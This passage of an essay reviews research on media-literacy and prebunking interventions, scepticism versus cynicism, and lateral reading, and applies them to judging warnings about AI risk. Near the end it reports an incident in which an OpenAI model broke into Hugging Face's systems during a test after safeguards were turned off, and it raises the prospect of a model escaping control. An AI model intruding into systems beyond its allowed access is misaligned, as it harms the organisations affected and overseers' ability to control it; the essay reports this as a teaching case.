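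Tests of individual games partly support the doubters. In Bad News, players learn the tricks of misinformation by pretending to spread it. *Re-examining the bad news game* found no evidence that playing it helped people tell true Indian headlines from false ones. An earlier reanalysis by Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham found that, in most experiments, the game made people more suspicious but no more discerning. It seems reasonable to think that some training improves discernment, but not to assume that a particular course does.

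Inoculation could also lead people to dismiss honest warnings about AI. According to Stafford, it teaches that playing on people's emotions is one sign of misinformation. Someone who has learned this might mistake an honest warning that everyone could die for manipulation because its language is frightening.

### Skills that people don't use

Most people can already tell true news from false fairly well when a researcher asks them to. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news (d = 1.12) and were slightly better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones (d = 0.32). If people already have the skill, they may believe false stories because they don't bother to use it, or because they use it only on claims they dislike.

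Consistent with this, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions*, a meta-analysis, found that paying people for correct answers improved their ability to tell true information from false without making them more suspicious. It did not find the same for any of the kinds of teaching it examined.

A lesson may also fail because it addresses the wrong weakness. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng argue in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that people fall for misinformation for different reasons and need different kinds of help. A lesson about motives could help someone who believes anything an AI researcher says, but someone who already dismisses everything AI companies say would probably learn more from a lesson on how outsiders confirm an incident.

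*Combatting the Misinformation Crisis* (Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier studies, found that training tends to improve people's detection of misinformation but has inconsistent effects on their attitudes. Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024), which covers poorer countries, suggests that teaching techniques may not be enough when a false claim touches people's group loyalties or deeply held beliefs. Longer courses may not help. Jeong and colleagues found that extra sessions improved results, but Democratic Erosion concludes that intensive programmes aren't necessarily better than brief ones at improving discernment. The two reviews measured different things, and a long course may teach people a lot about the media without changing how they judge a headline.

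### Can lessons in suspicion make people cynical?

In *You Think You Want Media Literacy… Do You?*, the technology scholar danah boyd (2018) worries that media-literacy lessons can backfire because they ask people to doubt what they see, when many Americans already distrust the news. When such people learn to look for hidden interests, they find some, since every news organisation has interests, and conclude that the media are lying. Lessons that take away a student's old beliefs without offering another way to make sense of the world also leave room for someone else to supply one.

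One of boyd's examples is the Russian broadcaster RT, which used the slogan "question more" in advertisements, including one that cast doubt on human-caused climate change. Another is the white supremacist who murdered nine people at a Charleston church in 2015. He had started by looking up a news story for himself, and a search then led him to a racist website. Both examples show that questioning the news can go badly wrong, but boyd doesn't claim a media-literacy course led to either.

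An investor who opposes AI regulation could run a similar advertisement, asking who pays the people who are frightening you and never mentioning whether they are right. The question is fair, but the investor could use it to stop people from considering a true warning.

Media-literacy teachers replied that boyd had misdescribed their work. Faith Rogow, whom BlogWalker quotes, wrote that students learn to "interrogate" what they see, which "isn't the same as doubting". Renee Hobbs pointed to classes where students analyse films, study propaganda and make public service announcements. Levine writes in *media literacy and the social discovery of reality* that Hobbs also wondered why boyd had criticised teachers when big media companies were making money by damaging public debate.

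The two sides are partly describing different kinds of teaching. Rogow and Hobbs describe good teaching, but boyd had already said that the ideal version hardly exists in American schools. She saw students there comparing CNN with Fox or being told not to trust Wikipedia. If she is right about ordinary lessons, the existence of excellent ones only partly answers her criticism.

The dispute depends on the difference between scepticism and cynicism. A sceptic wants evidence before believing a speaker, whereas a cynic has already decided that the speaker is lying or serving somebody's interests. Tsfati and Barnoy's *Media Cynicism, Media Skepticism and Automatic Media Trust* (2025) places people on one scale from automatic rejection to automatic trust, with sceptics in between. *Two Forms of Media Distrust* (2026) treats scepticism and cynicism as distinct kinds of distrust. Tsfati and Barnoy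 found that cynics and automatic trusters both judged the media along party lines, while sceptics' judgements didn't depend on their politics. Sceptics also followed more news, from a wider range of sources.

A survey of more than 1,000 people offers some support to each side. University of Kansas' *Study finds people more cynical toward news more likely to believe misinformation*, published in May 2026, reports that people who knew more about how the news works were more sceptical but less cynical. Cynical people were more likely to believe false claims about COVID-19 and politics, but so were people who trusted the media a lot, and sceptical people were no less likely than others to believe them. The survey can't show that cynicism makes people gullible, because people who believe a false story will naturally think that the journalists who contradict it are lying. Tamar Wilner, one of the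 researchers, acknowledges earlier evidence that news-literacy teaching can increase cynicism, which partly supports boyd's worry.

Practical tools may reduce students' cynicism. Mike Caulfield, who taught students to check online claims, said in an interview quoted in the News Literacy Project's *News Lit Tips* that they seem cynical because they feel overwhelmed, and that the cynicism "goes away" once they have quick methods to apply. This is a teacher's impression rather than a trial result.

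A cynic may be right that Anthropic's warnings are advertising and Meta's reassurances are lobbying. But he would have said the same however dangerous AI was, so neither judgment is evidence about the danger.

### What if nobody knows the right answer?

The researchers in these experiments could score people's answers because they already knew which stories were true. They can't do that with Hubinger's 10% estimate for the next decade. The estimate may still have been reasonable if humanity survives to 2036, because events with a 10% chance usually don't happen, and if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the answers. A teacher who marks a student down for believing or dismissing Hubinger is therefore grading the student's opinion.

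Students can still learn to check the parts of a warning that can be verified. One well-tested method is lateral reading, which means leaving a web page to see what other sources say about whoever is behind it. In 2022 Sam Wineburg and colleagues reported a trial with 499 American high-school students. Those who had six lessons on such methods became better at judging online sources than those who had ordinary classes. Lateral reading suits AI warnings because a reader can look up a speaker's employer and shareholdings without understanding how a language model works.

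OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 that its AI had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test is a good case to practise on. It was an alarming statement by a company about its own product, and a reader could check it with four questions:

- **Who said it?** OpenAI did, about its own models, so the story didn't begin as a rumour or a rival's accusation.
- **What does OpenAI gain?** The news made its models look powerful, but it also brought a lawsuit, and OpenAI may have had little choice about disclosing the break-in.
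- **What was observed?** AI got into another organisation's computers. That it had "gone rogue" is an interpretation, and one that leaves out the safeguards OpenAI had turned off.
- **Who confirmed it?** METR did, after an investigation of its own.

A reader who did this would have good reason to believe that the break-in happened, that OpenAI's mistakes helped cause it, and that nobody made it up for publicity. She still wouldn't know whether a future model could escape and do something nobody can stop. The incident should make her take that possibility more seriously, but she can't use the four questions to work out how much more.

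Media literacy helps her less with Hubinger's estimate. She can look up his job and Anthropic's share sale, but his figure of 10% doesn't come from observation, and the fact that other researchers give similar odds doesn't confirm that he is right. To judge the estimate better, she would have to study the arguments about AI itself, which media literacy doesn't teach.

Lessons about AI might therefore help more than lessons about the media, but they need the right test. The AI-literacy experiment on political persuasion measured how people responded to a chatbot's arguments, which is different from how they respond to claims about AI. Teachers could test the latter with claims that already have answers, as long as they include both alarming and reassuring ones:

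| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | OpenAI's AI broke into another company's systems during a test | AI became smarter than any human by the end of 2025 |
| Reassuring | OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards before the break-in | The AI industry invented the idea that AI could cause human extinction |

Students would get the claim about 2025 wrong if they believed every alarming claim, and the one about the break-in wrong if they dismissed them all.
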